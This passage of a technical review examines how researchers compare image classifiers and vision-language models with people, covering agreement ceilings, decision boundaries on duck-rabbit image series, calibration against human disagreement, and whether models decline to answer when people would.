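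Dividing by a ceiling can mislead when the ceiling is low. Suppose a model's κ with people is 0.24 in one condition, where people's κ with each other is 0.40, and 0.04 in another, where people's κ with each other is 0.05. The ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, so the model seems more human-like in the second condition, where people barely agree with each other. Brain-Score and Xu and colleagues both divide by a ceiling, which is one reason to leave out conditions in which people are guessing.

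### Separating lapses from real differences

A ceiling of 0.43 could mean that people see differently or that each person is inconsistent. Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Decision-margin consistency*, tested this by repeating the edge-drawing experiment with 45 people, each of whom saw 80 drawings twice. If people disagreed only because they see differently, each person should have given the same answers both times. But a person's κ with their own earlier responses was only 0.54, compared with 0.31 between two different people.

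The researchers also report a correlation of 0.55 between a person's first and second responses. They square it and conclude that up to 69% of the variation in single responses is noise. Under the usual model of measurement, the correlation between two repeats is the stable share of the variation without squaring, so the noise would be about 45%, which is still large.

We can use the same data to estimate roughly how alike people's responses would be without lapses. Single responses from two different people correlated at 0.33. Dividing by 0.55, as in the noise correction above, gives 0.6. This is much higher than the raw correlation, but lapses don't appear to explain all of the disagreement between people.

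Measuring one person's true accuracy on one image is impractical. If someone recognises an image 75% of the time, the tester needs about 300 repetitions to estimate that figure to within five points. Alvarez and Konkle therefore average over people and ask a different question, which is whether people and models find the same images hard. For people, the difficulty of an image is the share of responses that were correct. For a model it is the decision margin, which is how far the score for the correct category exceeds the highest score for any wrong one:

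margin = (score for correct category − highest score for a wrong category) ÷ √2

If a model gives "dog" a score of 5 and "cat" a score of 3 for a picture of a dog, the margin is 1.4. If the scores were reversed, the margin would be −1.4. Decision-margin consistency is the correlation of these values across images. It uses more information than κ, which treats a narrow miss and a complete failure the same. But it requires access to a model's scores for every category, which many commercial models don't provide.

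Alvarez and Konkle applied the decision-margin measure to earlier data on silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. It showed much higher agreement between people than κ had, but only slightly higher agreement between people and models. It also reversed an earlier result from κ, which had shown more agreement among networks than among people. They conclude that lapses had hidden how similar people are, and that the gap between people and models is wider than κ had suggested.

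The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs care because some of the widening gap comes from how the human-human figure is calculated. That figure is the correlation between the average responses of two halves of the participants, adjusted upwards because each half is smaller than the full group. It rises with the number of participants, however much individuals differ. If single responses from any two people correlate at 0.33, the averages of two groups of ten will correlate at about 0.83, and those of two groups of 40 at about 0.95. Averaging also removes noise from both sides of a human-human comparison, but only from the human side of a comparison with a model, because the model had no noise to begin with.

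Decision-margin consistency shows that models predict what the average person finds difficult much less well than the data allow, but not how a model compares with one typical individual. A tester could find that out by treating a person like a model, averaging that person's repeated responses and correlating the averages with the rest of the group's responses.

### Scores above the ceiling

A model can score above the human-human ceiling. Suppose half the images in a test are easy and half are hard, and each person is right on 90% of the easy ones and wrong on 90% of the hard ones, with lapses and lucky guesses falling at random. Two people are then both right or both wrong on 82% of images, which gives a κ of 0.64. A model that is right on every easy image and wrong on every hard one agrees with each person on 90% of images, for a κ of 0.80. The model scores higher because it follows the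 pattern people share without their random lapses and lucky guesses, not because it is more human than they are.

Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest κ a model could reach with the recorded participants on model-vs-human. For every possible number of correct answers in a condition, they worked out which images a model should get right to agree best with the participants, broadly the images that most people recognised. They then kept the number that gave the highest κ. Averaged over the benchmark, the best attainable κ is 0.674, far above the 0.43 that people reach with each other, and it requires an accuracy of only 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the best attainable κ falls to zero. The human-human ceiling is therefore a reference point and not a mathematical limit, and a very accurate model may be unable to reach it.

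On silhouettes, the strongest models that Athreya and Malladi tested had κ values between 0.54 and 0.59, above the average of 0.489 between pairs of people. But the most typical of the ten participants scored 0.616 against the other nine. The researchers reasonably conclude that these models are about as consistent with the group as its most typical members. The test used only 80 images, and the highest scores among many models tend to include some luck, so these models might well score closer to the average if the test were repeated.

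A score above the ceiling can thus be evidence that a model predicts the common human response well, which is what someone wants from a stand-in for a panel of viewers. It isn't evidence that the model varies as people do. In a panel of ten viewers, some will have lapses or give a different response from the majority, but a model that always gives the same response shows none of this variation over ten runs.

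## Comparing where people and models draw the line between categories

Error scores only work for images with a correct answer, and a picture that is half duck and half rabbit has none. People and models can still call it a duck or a rabbit, so a researcher can compare their decision boundaries, the points at which their answers switch from one to the other. Two observers can recognise every clear duck and every clear rabbit and still switch at different points. This difference matters when a model sorts borderline images on people's behalf, such as when it decides which pictures viewers would find threatening.

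### From a series of images to a curve

To locate a boundary, a researcher makes a series of images that changes in small steps from one category to the other. Each image has a mix, α, which is 0 for a pure duck and 1 for a pure rabbit. People see the images in random order and choose between the two names. The share of "rabbit" answers usually rises along an S-shaped psychometric curve, which researchers often describe with the logistic formula

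P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − PSE)))

P is the probability of answering "rabbit". PSE is the point of subjective equality, the mix at which the observer gives each answer half the time, so it marks the boundary on this series. β sets how sharply the observer switches between answers. The slope at the PSE is β ÷ 4, which researchers call the observer's sensitivity.

In an invented example, people have a PSE of 0.50 and a β of 20, while a model has a PSE of 0.42 and a β of 40:

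| Mix (α) | Share of people who answer "rabbit" | Model's probability of "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a duck-rabbit mix of 0.46, 31% of people call the image a rabbit, but the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.83. People and the model both classify the images at the ends of the series correctly, so both would get a perfect score on an accuracy test that used only clear ducks and rabbits.

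Because of lapses, people's curve may level off at 98% instead of 100%, even for obvious rabbits. Researchers allow for this with a lapse rate, λ:

P = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(α − PSE)))

Without this correction, a few slips on clear images would make the switch look more gradual than it is.

### The duck-rabbit study

Hu and colleagues used an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to build such a series. The generator converts a written prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and produces a picture to fit it. The researchers mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

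mixed embedding = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit

The researchers used five mixes from 0.3 to 0.7 and six guidance scales, which control how strongly the prompt steers the generator. Ten random starting points for each combination gave 300 images. Twenty people viewed every image for half a second on their own phones or computers and answered "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers excluded one participant for unrealistic responses.

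They also tested eight ImageNet classifiers, whose 1,000 categories include no plain "duck" or "rabbit". For each image, the researchers averaged a classifier's probabilities for two duck labels (drake and red-breasted merganser) and, separately, for three rabbit labels (wood rabbit, hare and Angora). They then calculated the probability of "rabbit" by dividing the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages. For example, if the averages are 0.06 for ducks and 0.09 for rabbits, the probability of "rabbit" is 0.09 ÷ 0.15 = 0.6.

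People give answers, not probabilities, so the researchers drew one random answer per image, as if tossing a coin weighted by that probability. One pass through the images made one simulated participant. They created 19 for each classifier, to match the 19 people, and fitted the same curve to everyone. The supplement gives these averages, with 0.5 added here to convert each bias into a boundary:

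| | Boundary at guidance 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 | Sensitivity at guidance 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.494 | 0.480 | 0.485 | 3.94 | 6.37 | 6.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.436 | 5.11 | 7.92 | 8.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.427 | 0.455 | 0.445 | 4.10 | 8.54 | 9.03 |
| AlexNet | 0.362 | 0.418 | 0.464 | 3.19 | 7.23 | 3.92 |

All eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier in the series than people did, at every guidance scale. People's boundaries lay between 0.469 and 0.494, and the classifiers' between 0.362 and 0.464. At guidance 7.5, ResNet-50 is evenly split between the two categories at a mix of 0.419, where people's average curve implies that only about one person in five would answer "rabbit".

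On 120 further clear images, made from the pure prompts, seven classifiers made no errors and AlexNet made one. The unequal number of labels doesn't explain the shift, because averaging over three rabbit labels and two duck labels holds the rabbit probability down. Both duck labels describe particular kinds of duck, so a partly formed, generic duck might score low on both. This explanation is more plausible, and the test on clear images can't rule it out for the mixed ones.

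Seven of the classifiers were also more sensitive than people at every guidance scale. AlexNet was less sensitive than people at the lowest scale and the two highest. These figures may be unreliable, because many of the published confidence intervals for sensitivity don't contain their own estimates. For example, the estimate for people at guidance 7.5 is 6.37, but the interval runs from 4.38 to 5.90. The classifiers' intervals at that scale are also higher than people's, so the direction of the difference is probably right.

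Sensitivity also depends on how confident a classifier's probabilities are. Halving the invented model's scores before converting them to probabilities would lower its β from 40 to 20 but leave its boundary at 0.42. Comparing boundaries is therefore more meaningful than comparing sensitivities. However, the boundary's confidence intervals are too narrow. A classifier's 19 simulated participants differ only in their coin tosses, so the intervals don't account for how far its boundary would move with a new set of images.

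The researchers repeated the study with 20 other people and a series from elephant to rabbit. They conclude that people were again less biased than the classifiers, with a boundary closer to the midpoint of 0.5. This holds on average, but at the lowest guidance scale people's boundary was 0.526, further from the midpoint than seven of the eight classifiers' boundaries. The difference in sensitivity was also less consistent. All eight classifiers were more sensitive than people at guidance scales of 7.5 and 10, but five were less sensitive at 15.

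### Why the midpoint is not a neutral reference

The midpoint of the series is where one generator gives the two embeddings equal weight, but the resulting picture may not look half duck and half rabbit to anyone.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, found that evenly spaced steps between two prompts do not give evenly spaced images. The image may hardly change over a long stretch and then change a lot over a short one. In a series from a woman wearing an oxygen mask to a lion, the lion dominated. The method works better for related prompts such as "a dog" and "a cat", so a series between two animals may be less distorted.

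*ELROND* (2026) generated 700 image series between different concepts and measured the images with CLIP. Straight paths between prompts became strongly curved in CLIP's representation of the images. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) warns of similar distortions when researchers mix a generator's random starting noise instead of its prompts.

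This matters because renumbering the pictures can change whether people or the model appear more biased. Suppose a researcher labels each image in the invented example with the square root of α. People's boundary moves from 0.50 to 0.71 and the model's from 0.42 to 0.65. The model's boundary is now closer to the midpoint, so the model appears less biased than people, even though the pictures and answers are unchanged.

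Any such renumbering leaves the order of the boundaries unchanged, because the model still switches before people do. Hu and colleagues' finding that people and classifiers draw the line in different places therefore stands, but their description of people as less biased depends on the generator. Comparing the classifiers directly with people also makes the elephant-rabbit results more consistent. With AlexNet excluded, the classifiers' boundaries were closer to the elephant end than people's in 41 of 42 comparisons, so they again switched to "rabbit" earlier. The average gap was about 0.02, compared with 0.06 in the duck-rabbit series.

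Researchers can also build a series by rotating a picture instead of mixing prompts. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, rotated a classic duck-rabbit drawing one degree at a time and showed it to five vision-language models from the LLaVA family. All five favoured the duck when the drawing was upright, and a slight turn made "rabbit" more likely. The models might have memorised such a famous drawing, so the researchers also generated 50 new pictures that look like a different animal after a quarter turn. Each model's answer flipped at some angle for between 37 and 44 of these pictures, and the researchers located that angle by fitting a logistic curve.

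The wording of the question also changed the models' answers. Adding "It's Easter" made rabbit-related answers more likely, as it does for people. Such hints had almost no effect when the picture clearly showed only the other animal. A vision-language model's boundary therefore depends on the question as well as the picture series, and a tester has to report both. The comparison with people is loose, because Takatsuki and colleagues relied on earlier human studies and didn't test people on the new pictures.

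### Digits near a model's boundary

Another approach is to generate images on a model's boundary and ask whether people find them ambiguous too. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, did this with handwritten digits and five classifiers. Half of their images made one classifier divide its probability between two digits, such as 3 and 7. The other half made one classifier label the image "3" and another label it "7". An image generator trained on real handwriting kept the images looking natural, and another model, trained on people's judgements, steered it away from shapes that people wouldn't accept as digits.

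Participants named each digit with no time limit. The researchers removed 154 of the 400 participants for misreading too many clear digits. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images, about six per image. The researchers call the collection variMNIST, after MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

People disagreed about more than half of the images, so a classifier's boundary is a useful place to look for images that people find ambiguous. But the overlap between human and model boundaries depended heavily on the digits. An image counted as successful if at least 80% of answers named one of the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%. More than 35% of the images meant to fall between 1 and 7, or between 4 and 9, succeeded, compared with fewer than 3% of those for 7 and 8.

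Wei and colleagues then tuned the classifiers on the whole group's answers, along with ordinary digits. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when all answers are the same and highest when they are evenly spread. For the VGG classifier, the rank correlation between its entropy and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Its accuracy on ordinary digits improved only slightly, so most of the change would not have shown up in a standard accuracy test.

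The correlation shows that the tuned model is uncertain about the images people disagree on, but not that it is uncertain between the same digits. A model could score just as well if it were uncertain between 3 and 8 on images that people split between 3 and 5. Group tuning also improved predictions of people's answers by about 20 percentage points, which is better evidence that the model's boundary moved towards people's.

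Tuning a model further on one person's answers added about 5 more points. Predictions improved for 241 participants and became slightly worse for five. Most of the gain came from images that people disagreed on. On generated pictures of animals, group tuning added about 4 points and individual tuning about 2.

A second experiment tests whether the individual gains come only from the extra training. The researchers tuned a model to each of 18 new participants, then generated digits that two participants' models classified differently. The two people split between the two intended answers 3 percentage points more often on these digits than on the original images. When they split, their answers matched their own models' predictions 12 points more often. Extra training alone wouldn't help a model predict which of two people will say "3", so the models had learned something about individuals,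 although the effect is small.

### Searching for images that expose a mismatch

Some older methods search for single images on which a model and people, or two models, part ways. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for images on which two models confidently disagree. Whatever people answer, at least one of the models must be wrong about them. To make an image that model A reads as 7 and model B as 3, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise this score:

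score = min{A's probability of 7, 1 − A's probability of 3, B's probability of 3, 1 − B's probability of 7}

The score is the lowest of the four values, so values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95 give a score of 0.85. An image therefore scores well only if both models are confident and neither accepts the other's answer. The researchers aimed for a score of at least 0.75.

Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 images of ordinary digits. When two standard classifiers disagreed about an image, it often looked meaningless to people. In those cases, the problem was that both models detected digits in images that people would place in neither category, not that either model had misplaced the line between 3 and 7.

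The model that best predicted people's ratings checks, for each digit, how well it could have generated the image as an example of that digit. But other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. On ordinary digits alone, this model predicted people's ratings less well than standard classifiers did, so a ranking based on controversial images may not apply to ordinary ones.

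In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's internal activity for a natural photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. The network gives the resulting image, called a model metamer, the same label as the photograph. People then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories. When the activity was matched at the last stages of standard networks, people did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise.

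Metamers show that a model's category can extend far beyond the human one. A network's "dog" category includes noise that nobody would call a dog, even if the network separates real dogs from real cats exactly where people do. Metamers can't reveal the opposite mismatch, in which people see two images as the same animal and the model does not.

Adversarial training made networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, but training networks to rely less on texture didn't. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly alter training images to fool the network and teach it to keep its original answer. Even after this training, people recognised metamers from the network's last stages less well than natural photographs.

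Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to look for small image changes that cross people's own category boundaries. They measured the size of a change by squaring the change in each of an image's 150,528 pixel values, adding the squares and taking the square root. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale, and they mostly studied changes of up to 30. Random changes of that size don't affect which animal people see.

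When changes designed with an adversarially trained network had a size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for one of the eight other animals, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal to the same extent had no effect, and neither did changes designed with a standard network to produce a particular animal. People's boundaries between categories therefore lie much closer to ordinary photographs than researchers had assumed, but only in certain directions.

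This result might suggest that adversarially trained networks draw their boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues tested that idea with 1,008 generated pictures, each designed to make two of four such classifiers disagree confidently. People chose between the two classifiers' answers, so exactly one of the pair matched each choice, and the four classifiers' match rates had to average about 50%. The rates ranged from 48.6% to 51.3%, but the design made this almost inevitable, so they don't show that the classifiers failed completely.

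The stronger evidence is that people largely agreed with one another about these pictures, and that none of the four classifiers was clearly more human-like than the rest. The 17 other models give a fairer estimate of the mismatch because they weren't used to make the pictures. They scored much better than chance but below both human ceilings. Adversarially trained networks seem to share some of the directions in which people's answers change, but not the whole boundary.

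### One series is one path

There are countless ways to change an image of a duck into one of a rabbit, and each may cross the boundary between the two categories at a different distance from the original image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured these distances for networks trained on small photographs. They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that altered a network's answer, then repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found, until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and for a normally trained network even the fiftieth change was too small to notice. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design did.

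A series that blends two animals follows only one of these routes, and Gaziv and colleagues' comparison shows how much the route matters for people too. If a model and people have the same PSE on one duck-rabbit series, they agree at one crossing point, but their boundaries may be far apart elsewhere. A broader claim requires several series between the same two categories, made with different generators, from different starting photographs or by rotation. If the model switches earlier than people on all of them, the difference probably comes from the model. If it switches earlier on some and later on others, the difference may come from how the researchers made the images.

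## Comparing uncertainty and refusal to answer

When people disagree about an image, a researcher can compare the full distribution of their answers with the model's probabilities, as well as comparing the points where the most likely answer changes. Suppose 60% of people call a blurred animal a cat and 40% call it a dog. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 99% picks the most popular answer, and the correct one if the animal is a cat, but its probabilities don't reflect the disagreement. A company that uses the model's confidence to decide which images a person should check could miss this one.

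### Distances between a model and a group of people

Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. If pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.67 nats for the 60/40 split, where nats are the unit for natural logarithms. Researchers often divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories so that its highest possible value is 1.

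A model's probabilities also have an entropy, but a model at 40% cat and 60% dog has the same entropy as the people in the example. Two other measures compare the distributions answer by answer, with qᵢ for the model's probability of answer i:

cross-entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

total variation distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Cross-entropy is the average penalty for predicting each person's answer. When 60% of people say "cat" and 40% say "dog", a model that gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1% has a penalty of 0.01 for each person who says "cat" and 4.61 for each person who says "dog", so the average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61 ≈ 1.85 nats. The lowest possible value is the entropy of people's answers, 0.67 nats, which a model reaches only by giving exactly 60/40. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to make the two distributions match, which is 0.39 here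 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model's probabilities (cat/dog) | Model's answer | Cross-entropy with people | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Cat | 0.67 | 0 |
| 80/20 | Cat | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 99/1 | Cat | 1.85 | 0.39 |
| 99.99/0.01 | Cat | 3.68 | 0.40 |
| 40/60 | Dog | 0.75 | 0.20 |

If the animal is a cat, the model in the last row is wrong, but by both measures it is closer to people than the model at 99/1 is. The two measures differ most when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that somebody chose. Going from 99% to 99.99% confidence doubles the cross-entropy but hardly changes the total variation distance, so a few people's careless answers can dominate cross-entropy.

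Cross-entropy works with only one human answer per image, while total variation distance needs enough people to estimate the share who give each answer. A model that exactly predicted a true 60/40 split would still differ from the votes of five people by 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.05 for 51 people.

### How calibration differs

Ordinary calibration asks whether a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

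calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A model can be well calibrated and still differ greatly from people. Suppose there are 100 photographs of cats, and for each one 60% of people say cat and 40% say dog. A model that assigns 99% to cat and 1% to dog on every photograph is always right, so its calibration error is only 1 percentage point, but its probability for cat is 39 points higher than the share of people who say cat. A model that assigns 60% to cat and 40% to dog matches people exactly, but its calibration error is 40 points because it is always right with only 60% confidence.

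Many tests treat the majority answer as the correct one. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used a text task to show that measuring calibration against the majority does not work when people disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* illustrates the problem with invented data, in which annotators split 70/30 on one group of points. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by one number so that its confidence fits the labels. This reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. However, it also made the model more confident about the points that annotators disputed, which increased the error against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

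Calibrating on individual human answers avoids this. The paper tested the method on CIFAR-10H, the set of 10,000 small photographs that Stutz and colleagues examined. Each image has between 47 and 63 human answers, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). One network's calibration error against people's answers was 4.29% after ordinary temperature scaling and 1.51% after scaling to the full response distributions. Using a single human answer for each of the 5,000 calibration images worked almost as well, at 1.53%, so the correction does not require many answers per image.

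Even a model calibrated to human answers may not match people on a given image. Suppose people are unanimous on half the images and split 60/40 on the rest. A model that assigns 80% probability to the most popular answer on every image is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of all human answers agree with its top choice. But on every image, that probability differs by 0.20 from the share of people who chose the answer, and the model's confidence doesn't distinguish disputed images from unanimous ones. Baan and colleagues therefore propose comparing a model with people item by item.

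### Whether models hesitate where people disagree

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared the entropy of human votes on each test image with the uncertainty of each of eight image classifiers. They also checked whether all eight models gave the same answer. They used images from CIFAR-10H and FER+, a collection of small greyscale photographs of faces. For each face in FER+, up to ten people chose one of eight expressions.

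| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 3,572 |
| Rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Images on which people divide | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| Images on which people divide but all eight models agree | 50.4% | 33.5% |

The 50.4% figure greatly overstates how often these models miss real ambiguity, because an image counts as divided if even one of about 51 people gives a different answer. If each person slipped at random on 2% of the images, 64% of images would have at least one stray vote even if none were ambiguous, which is almost exactly the share that were divided. Singh and Pakrashi themselves note that most of the divided images have low entropy, and Stutz and colleagues found real doubt about the most popular answer for only 178 of the 10,000 images.

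People's second choices tended to be similar animals, such as a horse for a deer, so not all of the disagreement comes from slips. But stray votes probably also lower the correlations on CIFAR-10H, since chance largely decides whether a clear image gets no dissenting votes or two. The study doesn't report how well disagreement among half of the raters predicts disagreement among the other half, which would show how high a correlation is possible.

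The FER+ result is more convincing. Random slips at the same rate would make ten raters disagree on only 18% of the images, but they disagreed on 72%. Setting a confidence threshold helped only partly. For the roughly half of faces where the models' average confidence was above 95%, the average entropy of people's labels was 0.156, down from 0.247 for all faces (the maximum is 1). One dissenter in ten would produce an entropy of 0.156. A system that accepted every confident answer would therefore still label many disputed expressions without human review.

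The models had learned from one label per image, so their training data didn't show which images people dispute. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) trained four types of network on people's full response distributions for a similar set of photographs. These networks were less confident on images that people found uncertain. The pattern weakened when training used only the majority label, which suggests that the training labels cause at least part of the mismatch.

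### Judging statements about pictures

Visual entailment allows a similar test of vision-language models, using sentences. An observer sees a picture and a statement, and decides whether the picture supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) collected five people's judgements on each of 225 items. The same five people also judged each statement against a written caption instead of the picture. The study then tested 13 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using the probabilities the models gave to the three options.

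| | With captions | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority answer | 70.1% to 91.4% | 45.2% to 61.8% |
| Total variation distance from people | 0.185 to 0.337 | 0.388 to 0.561 |
| Median rank correlation between a model's entropy and human uncertainty | 0.235 | 0.147 |

A model that assigned each option a probability of one third on every item would be 0.50 away from people on the picture task. The best model did only moderately better, and the worst did worse. Much of the distance comes from mistakes. When most people said that the picture contradicted the statement, the models agreed at most 41.8% of the time. The researchers also chose items for which replacing the caption with a picture was likely to matter, so these items may be harder than typical ones.

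Riedler and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. On the picture task, average confidence was 5.41 when all five agreed and still 4.76 when they split three to two. People who disagree may each feel fairly sure, so the spread of votes does not measure individual doubt.

### Predicting recorded choices

*HumanDec* fine-tuned four small vision-language models on the model-vs-human images, once with people's answers as the target and once with the correct labels, and reports cross-entropy on individual people's answers. This gave 36 comparisons across four models, three types of image held out of training and three repetitions. On the held-out images, models trained on human answers had clearly lower cross-entropy in 31 comparisons, and the other five were inconclusive. On ImageNet16H, a separate experiment with 145 people, training on correct labels did better in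 29 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive.

To explain such results, the paper splits cross-entropy into two parts:

cross-entropy = cost of predicting whether people are right + share of wrong answers × cost of predicting which wrong answer they give

Suppose 60% of people label a degraded picture of a bear "bear", 30% "dog" and 10% "cat". A model with exactly these probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.67 + 0.22 ≈ 0.90, where the first part measures the choice between "bear" and the other answers, and the second measures the choice between "dog" and "cat". If a model swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "cat", the first part stays the same but the second rises to 0.44, for a total of 1.12.

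On the held-out images, training on human answers improved the second part in all 36 comparisons. On ImageNet16H, it clearly improved the second part in only five and worsened the first part in 32. Even there, when a person made a mistake, the top answer from models trained on human answers matched that mistake 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. This small gain may matter more than the overall score to someone who wants to find misleading images. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the images, people and procedure all changed between the two experiments.

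Cross-entropy rankings can also depend on temperature scaling. Two of the four models were decision models, which their developers had trained further to choose among fixed options. Before any fine-tuning, both predicted people's choices on ImageNet16H better than the models they came from when temperature scaling was applied. Without scaling, one of them did worse than the model it came from in all three tests. Fine-tuning on human answers shrank or reversed the decision models' advantage in 16 of 18 comparisons.

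### Blood cells that specialists find hard

A model's confidence can be useful without matching the spread of human answers, if it is lowest on the images that experts get wrong. Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2024) tested this with microscope images of blood cells in *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*. Their classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise once for each possible cell type, and chooses the type with the smallest prediction error.

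Six experts classified cells and rated their own confidence. The researchers plotted each expert's accuracy against the model's confidence and, separately, against the experts' combined confidence. The model's confidence better predicted when an expert would be right, and it separated the stronger experts from the weaker ones more clearly. A laboratory could use such a model to choose which cells need a second opinion.

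The reference label was the experts' consensus, so "accuracy" here means agreement with other experts. The result also concerns how the cells rank in difficulty, not the size of the probabilities. If 95%, 75% and 55% of experts agreed on three cells, a model with confidences of 99%, 98% and 97% would rank them perfectly but greatly understate the disagreement.

### VisAlign and the option to decline

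For some images, the human response is to give no answer. In 2023, Lee and colleagues designed VisAlign to test whether classifiers decline when people would. A model has to recognise ten mammals, including zebras, elephants and humans, or abstain. The test set has 900 images in eight categories:

| Group | Categories of image | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Must act | Ordinary photographs; animals in unusual places; photographs altered to fool a classifier | Name the animal |
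| Must abstain | Other objects; hybrids of two animals; close relatives, such as a donkey; drawings and sculptures | Decline |
| Uncertain | Cropped or corrupted photographs | Match the spread of human answers |

Only the uncertain images have crowd labels. Each worker judged 35 images, including ten to catch careless answers. The workers chose one of the mammals or a single option covering "none of these", "uncertain" and "unrecognisable", so someone who clearly saw a truck and someone who saw only a blur gave the same response. Lee and colleagues aimed to estimate the share of workers choosing each answer to within 5%, but with 134 answers per image, the 95% margin of error for an evenly split image would be about 8 percentage points.

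For the other seven categories, the researchers set the expected response themselves. Many people would call a drawing of a zebra a zebra, but VisAlign counts that answer as wrong because the drawing isn't realistic. A low score on drawings may therefore mean only that a model doesn't follow this rule.

VisAlign compares models' probabilities with people's using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1 like total variation distance but uses the square roots of the probabilities. VisAlign uses it partly because it should distinguish a model that leans towards one wrong answer from a model that spreads its doubt over several. Under the standard formula, it doesn't do this when people all give the same answer. If everyone says "tiger" and two models each give "tiger" a probability of 30%, both are 0.67 away from people, however they divide the other 70%.

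A second measure, the reliability score, is based on a model's final response. A correct answer or a correct refusal earns 1 point, an unnecessary refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. An uncertain image counts as "must act" if more than half of the people recognised the animal. If half or fewer did, refusing earns 1 point and naming the true animal earns 0.

The researchers combined five networks with seven ways of deciding when to abstain, and no combination did well on every category. One network, Swin Transformer, was 0.11 away from the expected response on ordinary photographs but 0.80 away on close relatives when it abstained according to the entropy of its probabilities. When it abstained according to how far an image was from its training images, the distance fell to 0.55 on close relatives but rose to 0.37 on ordinary photographs, because it abstained more on clear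 images.

The published scores imply that this second version, which was pretrained on ImageNet, earned 732 points and made 76 penalized errors. Its total would fall below zero once the penalty for an error reached about ten times the credit for a correct response. Lee and colleagues set c at 450 and 900, where two errors are enough to make any total negative, so the negative scores they report are not very informative. They also found that models more aligned with people had higher reliability scores, and concluded that alignment can serve as a proxy for reliability. However, the alignment and reliability scores come from the same images and labels, so a strong correlation was likely.

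### Whether vision-language models decline when people would

Newer models can respond that a photograph doesn't contain the answer, but they don't do so consistently. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) describes a diary study in which blind and low-vision people used an AI assistant to interpret images. Of 549 questions that the researchers judged answerable, the assistant left 81 unanswered and got 79 wrong. Yet it gave confident-sounding answers when text in a photograph was unreadable.

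The wording of the request strongly affects how often models reject a question. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested 11 models on 300 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. When asked the questions directly, the eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average and the three closed models 16.3%. When asked instead whether each question could be answered, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%, but they also rejected 22.8% and 31.6% of the answerable ones, respectively.

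Other models wrote and checked these questions, and a manual check of 100 examples found 93% of the labels correct. The results therefore measure whether models notice missing evidence, not whether they decline as often as people. The same applies to two benchmarks used in *Dr. No* (2026), which create unanswerable cases by altering a question or removing the correct option. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) uses the official "unanswerable" labels in VizWiz, a more natural collection of photographs and questions from blind people. These labels cover 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions, according to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026).

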